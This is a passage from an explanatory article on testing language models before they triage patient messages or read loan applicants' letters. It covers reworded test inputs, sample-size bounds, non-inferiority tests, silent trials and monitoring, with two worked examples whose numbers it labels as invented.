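| The test wordings resemble what people really send | Reword real messages, using the typos, dialects and layouts of past ones |
| The rewordings keep every relevant fact | Have checkers who took no part in the rewriting compare each pair |
| Wording changes few decisions | Subtract rerun noise from the flip rate |
| The model responds to facts that matter | Run positive controls |
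| The remaining errors are tolerable | Count each kind of error and weight it by the harm it does |
| No group gets worse results | Report errors, and the direction of flips, for each group |
| The model is no worse than current practice | Run a non-inferiority test on the same cases |
| People act well on the output | Run a trial with real users or reviewers |
| All of this stays true | Monitor the system and repeat the tests after launch |

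### Realistic wordings with the same facts

Invented test messages tend to misrepresent how patients write. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, with 41 messages that physicians had written for testing. Colloquial language appeared in 59% of the real messages but only 20% of the invented ones. The invented messages more often contained abbreviations (37% against 25%) and references that the reader has to fill in (29% against 8%). A hospital can avoid this mismatch by measuring how common each feature is in its own past messages and matching those rates when it rewords them for testing.

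Real messages can also be much harder for models than test cases. Three physicians found a hazard, such as a possible overdose, in 165 of 2,000 messages. GPT-5.5 flagged 53 of the 165, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 49 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 3, although their instructions were to escalate when in doubt. Gemini flagged only 13 of the 2,000 messages, so it may have used a different definition of "hazard" from the physicians. Basu and colleagues didn't reword the messages, so we can't tell how much the wording contributed to the misses. None of these models was the newest by late 2026, but the results are a good reason for a hospital to test models on its own messages before trusting a high score from elsewhere.

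The people or models that check the rewordings need testing too. Priest accepted a checker only if it caught at least 80% of the facts he had deliberately altered. Doctors' decisions are a weaker check because, as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge, physicians can give the same yes-or-no answer to two versions of a case that aren't clinically equivalent. If checkers disagree about some pairs, the hospital can report the flip rate both with and without those pairs.

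### How many cases are enough

Suppose a hospital rewords *n* urgent messages and none of them flips to "routine". The true rate of dangerous flips could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no flips in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

p ≈ 3/n

so with 95% confidence the true rate is below 3/n. To show that it is below 0.1%, the hospital needs about 3,000 cases without a dangerous flip. If it sees one, it needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim, and if it sees two, about 6,300.

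Only cases where a dangerous flip is possible count towards *n*. About 8% of the Medicaid messages contained a hazard, so a hospital with similar patients would need about 36,000 messages to find 3,000 hazards. Even if a model missed none of Basu and colleagues' 165 hazards, that would show only that its miss rate is below 1.8%.

Paraphrases don't solve this problem. Ten wordings of 300 messages make 3,000 texts, but if the model understands a patient's problem in one wording, it will probably understand it in the others. The formula for correlated votes applies here as well:

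effective number of cases = 3,000 / (1 + 9ρ)

If the correlation ρ between results for the same patient is 0.5, the 3,000 texts provide as much information as about 545 independent cases, which gives a limit of 0.55%. A more cautious estimate counts only the 300 patients, which gives a limit of 1%. Testing extra wordings is still useful because it helps find the worst ones.

Patients who share a clinician are also partly alike. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, allowed for this when planning a trial in Kenya. They divided their sample size by 1.5, so 9,000 consultations counted as 6,000.

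### Showing that a model is no worse than current practice

If a hospital finds no significant difference between a model and its nurses, it hasn't shown that the two are equally good. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new method is worse by at least some margin M, and the evidence has to rule that out. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets out the method for drugs. Adapted to error rates, the hospital has to show that

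(model's error rate) − (current error rate) < M

and it succeeds if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is below M. The most efficient design gives both the model and the staff the same N cases. If *b* is the number that only the model gets wrong and *c* the number that only the staff get wrong, the interval is approximately

(b − c)/N ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

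A model can pass a non-inferiority test and still be worse. The FDA gives an example in which the whole confidence interval lies between zero and the non-inferiority margin, so the new drug is both non-inferior and significantly less effective.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) tells drug companies to fix the margin before the trial and to justify it by how much loss would be clinically acceptable. It recommends consulting experts or patient representatives when evidence is sparse. A company should not choose a margin because its sample is too small for a stricter one, or widen it because it expects the product to be more convenient. A hospital can convert the margin into a number of missed messages. If it receives 4,000 urgent messages a year, a margin of 2 percentage points means accepting up to 80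 more missed messages a year. Priest set his limits for group gaps after seeing the results, so he treats them only as descriptions of size. A lender that wants to rely on such a limit has to write it down before seeing the results.

Careless testing makes a bad model look better here. If 20% of the answer key were random, a model that is right 85% of the time and nurses who are right 95% of the time would appear to differ by 8 points instead of 10, and the model would pass if the allowed margin were 9 points. The EMA calls a trial's ability to detect real differences "assay sensitivity". Positive controls check for something similar, since a test that can't detect the effect of a changed fact will miss most other effects too.

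*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a ChatGPT model with two intensive care specialists at predicting a dangerous complication of brain haemorrhage. In the main analysis, the model was non-inferior in all three phases of the illness. When the researchers converted its probabilities to the four categories the specialists had used, it no longer met that standard in the first phase. The model falsely reassured less often than the specialists, but only because it called patients high-risk more readily. A hospital should therefore test the output in the form its staff will see, and count false alarms as well as misses.

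### From offline tests to wider use

Testing should start where mistakes can't hurt anyone. The hospital or lender first runs the model on past cases and reworded versions of them. Next comes a silent trial, in which the model processes live cases but the people making decisions don't see its output. Then a small group of staff uses the model under supervision, and wider use follows only if that goes well.

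Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a fault that the first stage missed and the second caught. Their model used ultrasound images of infants' kidneys to predict which kidneys would need surgery. On images held back from the original data, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In a silent trial at a Toronto children's hospital in 2020, it scored 0.50 and predicted surgery for every kidney. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the score to 0.85. No doctor would notice the change in format, but it had made the model useless. No patient was harmed, because the doctors never saw the model's predictions.

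A hospital can also use a silent trial to measure flips by giving the model reworded copies of live messages. The trial won't show how staff would react to the output, because they don't see it. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found no clear guidelines for silent trials and huge variation in how researchers run them.

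Researchers have more guidance for the later stages. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends following a silent trial with studies of how clinicians use the tool, including how often they override it and whether they trust it too much. It recommends a randomised trial after that. It also points researchers to three published guidelines, which are DECIDE-AI for early use by clinicians, SPIRIT-AI for trial plans and CONSORT-AI for trial reports. These guidelines cover what to record and publish, but they don't set a pass mark. A lender could run the same studies in the same order with underwriters.

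### When to test again

The evidence applies to the system that the hospital or lender tested, so a change to any part of that system can make the evidence out of date. The hospital or lender should retest whenever it adopts a new model version, prompt or answer format, redesigns a form, or starts serving a new group of users, such as patients at a clinic where many people write in Spanish. It should also retest after a serious mistake in use, even if nothing is known to have changed.

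A lender also needs regular checks because a model's decisions can change without notice. GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap in loan approvals grew by five points in three months although the version stayed the same. The lender can run the same 1,000 test cases every week and count the decisions that differ from those at launch. If 1% of decisions change by chance on a rerun, about ten will differ in a typical week and 18 or more will differ in fewer than 2% of weeks, so 18 is a reasonable trigger for a full retest. When comparing an old prompt with a new one, the lender should run both on the same day, as Priest did with his original and standardised complaints, so that a change in the underlying model isn't mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

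*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

### Worked example: sorting patients' messages

All the numbers in this example are invented. A group of clinics receives 100,000 messages a year. Staff mark each one "urgent", which means a nurse answers within the hour, or "routine", which means within two days. The clinics are considering using a language model either to replace the staff who sort the messages or to act as a second reader that can move a message from routine to urgent but never from urgent to routine.

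Before testing, the clinics set these limits:

- To replace staff, the model may miss at most 2 percentage points more urgent messages than they do, both overall and among patients writing in a second language.
- To replace staff, it must also be shown to flip fewer than 0.1% of life-threatening messages to routine after rewording.
- Either arrangement must do less total harm than current practice, with one missed urgent message counting as much as 50 needless urgent answers.

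Three clinicians label 30,000 past messages, which takes each of them 500 hours at a minute a message. They find 1,200 urgent ones, of which 150 are life-threatening. The clinics then compare the model's decisions on the urgent messages with those that staff made at the time:

| | Model caught it | Model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff caught it | 1,044 | 60 |
| Staff missed it | 72 | 24 |

The model missed 84 messages (7%) and the staff missed 96 (8%). The difference is −1.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.9 to +0.9. The upper end is below 2 points, so the model passes overall.

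The model doesn't pass for patients writing in a second language. Of their 240 urgent messages, the model missed 18 that staff caught, and staff missed 16 that the model caught. The model's miss rate was only 0.8 percentage points higher, but the confidence interval runs from −3.9 to +5.6 points. If the model and staff were equally good for these patients, the clinics would need about 2,800 urgent messages from them, or about three and a half years' worth, for the model to have an 80% chance of passing.

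Next, the clinics reword the 1,116 urgent messages that the model caught. The model misses 33 of the reworded messages, compared with 11 when it rereads the originals, so rewording adds about 2 percentage points to the miss rate. As a positive control, the clinics add a warning sign to 500 routine messages, and the model marks 490 of them urgent. It still marks all 150 reworded life-threatening messages urgent, but with a sample that small, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/150, or 2%, at 95% confidence. That is 20 times the limit. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 life-threatening messages with no misses, or six years of the clinics' mail.

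Finally, they work out the harm per 1,000 messages, of which 40 are urgent:

| Arrangement | Urgent messages missed | Needless urgent answers | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 3.2 | 144 | 304 |
| Model alone | 2.8 | 154 | 294 |
| Staff, with the model as second reader | 0.8 | 230 | 270 |

The clinics adopt the model as a second reader instead of replacing staff, starting with a three-month silent trial. A flip is much less dangerous in this role. If a typo makes the model overlook an urgent message, staff have already read it, so the patient is no worse off than today. The same is true for patients writing in a second language, so the clinics don't have to wait years for better evidence about them.

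Several results would reverse the decision. The second reader prevents 2.4 misses per 1,000 messages but adds about 86 needless urgent answers, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 36 times as bad as a needless answer. The clinics put that figure at 50, but they might have to lower it if nurses reported that the extra alerts were delaying replies to patients who were ill. Staff may also become careless once they know that the model will check their work. If they missed more than about 15% of urgent messages and the model still caught three-quarters of those, total harm would be higher than it is today. The clinics therefore have to measure, during supervised use, how many urgent messages staff miss before the model's check.

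### Worked example: reading applicants' explanations

The numbers here are invented too. A lender uses a scorecard that refuses people with recent missed payments. Each year, 2,000 of the people it refuses have sent a letter explaining why they missed payments, and nobody reads the letters. Underwriters go through a past year's letters and check the supporting documents. They conclude that 500 of the applicants should have been approved because their problem, such as an illness, was temporary and had ended.

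The lender wants a language model to read the letters and recommend a decision. The lender sets two requirements in advance. The whole 95% interval for the difference in approval rates between fluent letters and letters with second-language errors must be within 1 percentage point of zero, and at least 95% of positive controls must succeed.

Staff who know the applicants' languages write two versions of each letter, one fluent and one with the kinds of mistake they see in real letters. Underwriters who took no part in the writing confirm that the facts match. The model gives different decisions on 140 of the 2,000 pairs, compared with 20 when it is given the same letter twice. Of those 140, 100 favour the fluent version and 40 the other. The gap is 3.0 points, with an interval from 1.8 to 4.2, so the lender rejects this design.

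The lender then tries a narrower design. The model copies the cause of the problem, its start and end dates and the type of supporting document into a form. The applicant corrects the form if necessary, and a fixed rule makes the decision. The lender repeats the whole test, since a fix can create a new bias, and the new design passes. Even before applicants make corrections, only 24 pairs flip, 13 in favour of the fluent version and 11 in favour of the other, compared with 16 when the model reads identical letters twice. The gap is 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.6. For the positive control, staff change the 500 qualifying letters to say that the problem is continuing, and the system refuses 485 of the altered applications (97%).

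The current scorecard ignores the letters, so the new system makes the lender slightly less consistent, but it approves 450 of the 500 people who should have been approved, along with 30 who should not. Whether the lender benefits depends on how many of these 480 people repay. The lender can't tell from past data, because it refused them all. If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $8,000, the lender breaks even when one borrower in nine (11.1%) defaults.

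The lender decides to go ahead for one year, with an underwriter checking the documents before each approval. It will expand only if the whole interval for the default rate is then below 11.1%. If 34 of the 480 borrowers default, the rate will be 7.1%, with an interval from 4.8% to 9.4%, and the lender could expand. If 48 default, the rate will be 10%, but the interval will run from 7.3% to 12.7%, so the lender should not expand.

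The system passed the fairness test narrowly. If 30 pairs had flipped, 21 in favour of the fluent version and 9 in favour of the other, the upper end of the interval would have been 1.1 points and the system would have failed. Such a close result is a good reason to repeat the test during the first year.

### Who should carry the burden of proof

Bean and colleagues want developers to test medical chatbots with a diverse group of real users before releasing them to the public, and they judged that none of the models in their experiment was ready to advise patients directly. The opposing argument is that delay also harms people. While developers test a useful tool, patients who can't afford a doctor go without help, and lenders refuse borrowers whose letters nobody reads.

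Both sides can be right, depending on the tool. Suppose there is a probability *q* that a tool is beneficial and prevents *g* bad outcomes a year, and otherwise it causes *h* extra ones. A trial would take *t* years and settle the question. Without a trial, a harmful tool stays in use for *s* years before anyone notices and withdraws it. Releasing the tool first is better if

q × g × t > (1 − q) × h × s

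With invented values of q = 0.8, g = 5, h = 10 and t = 1, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2s, so immediate release is better only if monitoring would detect a harmful tool within two years. The dispute is largely about how long a trial takes and how quickly anyone would notice harm without one.

**Advice only.** The maker of a chatbot that advises patients at home rarely learns what happened to them, so *s* could be very long. Advice may therefore not be the least risky use, even though the chatbot makes no decisions. A basic user trial is quick. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks and paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. If *t* is eight weeks instead of a year, immediate release is better only if monitoring would expose the harm within about four months. Patients lose nothing from a delay unless the tool helps them, and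 participants who used the chatbots in the trial did no better than those who used their normal sources.

Patients already ask general chatbots about their symptoms, which is a good reason to include one in the trial as a comparison. Supporters of early release can argue that holding back a better product leaves these patients with a worse one, but the trial is needed to find out whether the new product is better. A trial of this size can't rule out rare harms, and requiring it to do so would keep even a good chatbot off the market.

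The case for releasing a model before proof is complete is strongest when it advises a professional who makes the decision and the organisation records the outcomes. The Kenyan trial shows how much proof is practical to gather. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without advice from GPT-4o and enrolled 9,691 patients in less than three months. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large increase in treatment failures is therefore unlikely, but the trial did not establish a benefit.

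The study provides much less evidence about rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital, but the researchers warn that these similar numbers don't show the groups were equally safe. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. If regulators required that much evidence in advance, few hospitals could introduce an assistant, so staged release with monitoring is the more sensible rule.

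Professionals are an imperfect safeguard, though. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the Kenyan system had raised its most serious alert. It rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but judged clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. So at least 634 of the unjustified decisions involved good advice. A hospital that relies on its doctors to follow good advice and reject bad advice needs to check that they do both.

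When nobody reviews a model's output, every mistake reaches a patient or borrower, so whoever wants to remove the reviewer should bear the burden of proof. For unassisted triage, Basu and colleagues required a system to catch at least 80% of hazards and correctly clear at least 80% of harmless messages. They based this standard on the trial of an AI system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes, the first that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor. It scored 87% and 91% on the same two measures. No model or combination of models they tested met the standard.

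Adding clinicians helped, but they still had to review most messages. The arrangement that caught 94% of hazards sent 878 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician. Of the 122 it cleared without review, five contained a hazard, or about 4%, compared with 8% of all messages.

In lending, the evidence needed to justify automation can differ for approvals and refusals. The lender finds out about a wrong approval when the borrower stops paying, but it never finds out about a wrong refusal, which mostly harms the applicant. A lender could therefore reasonably automate approvals on less evidence than refusals, if it caps the amount at stake and doesn't lend people more than they can repay.
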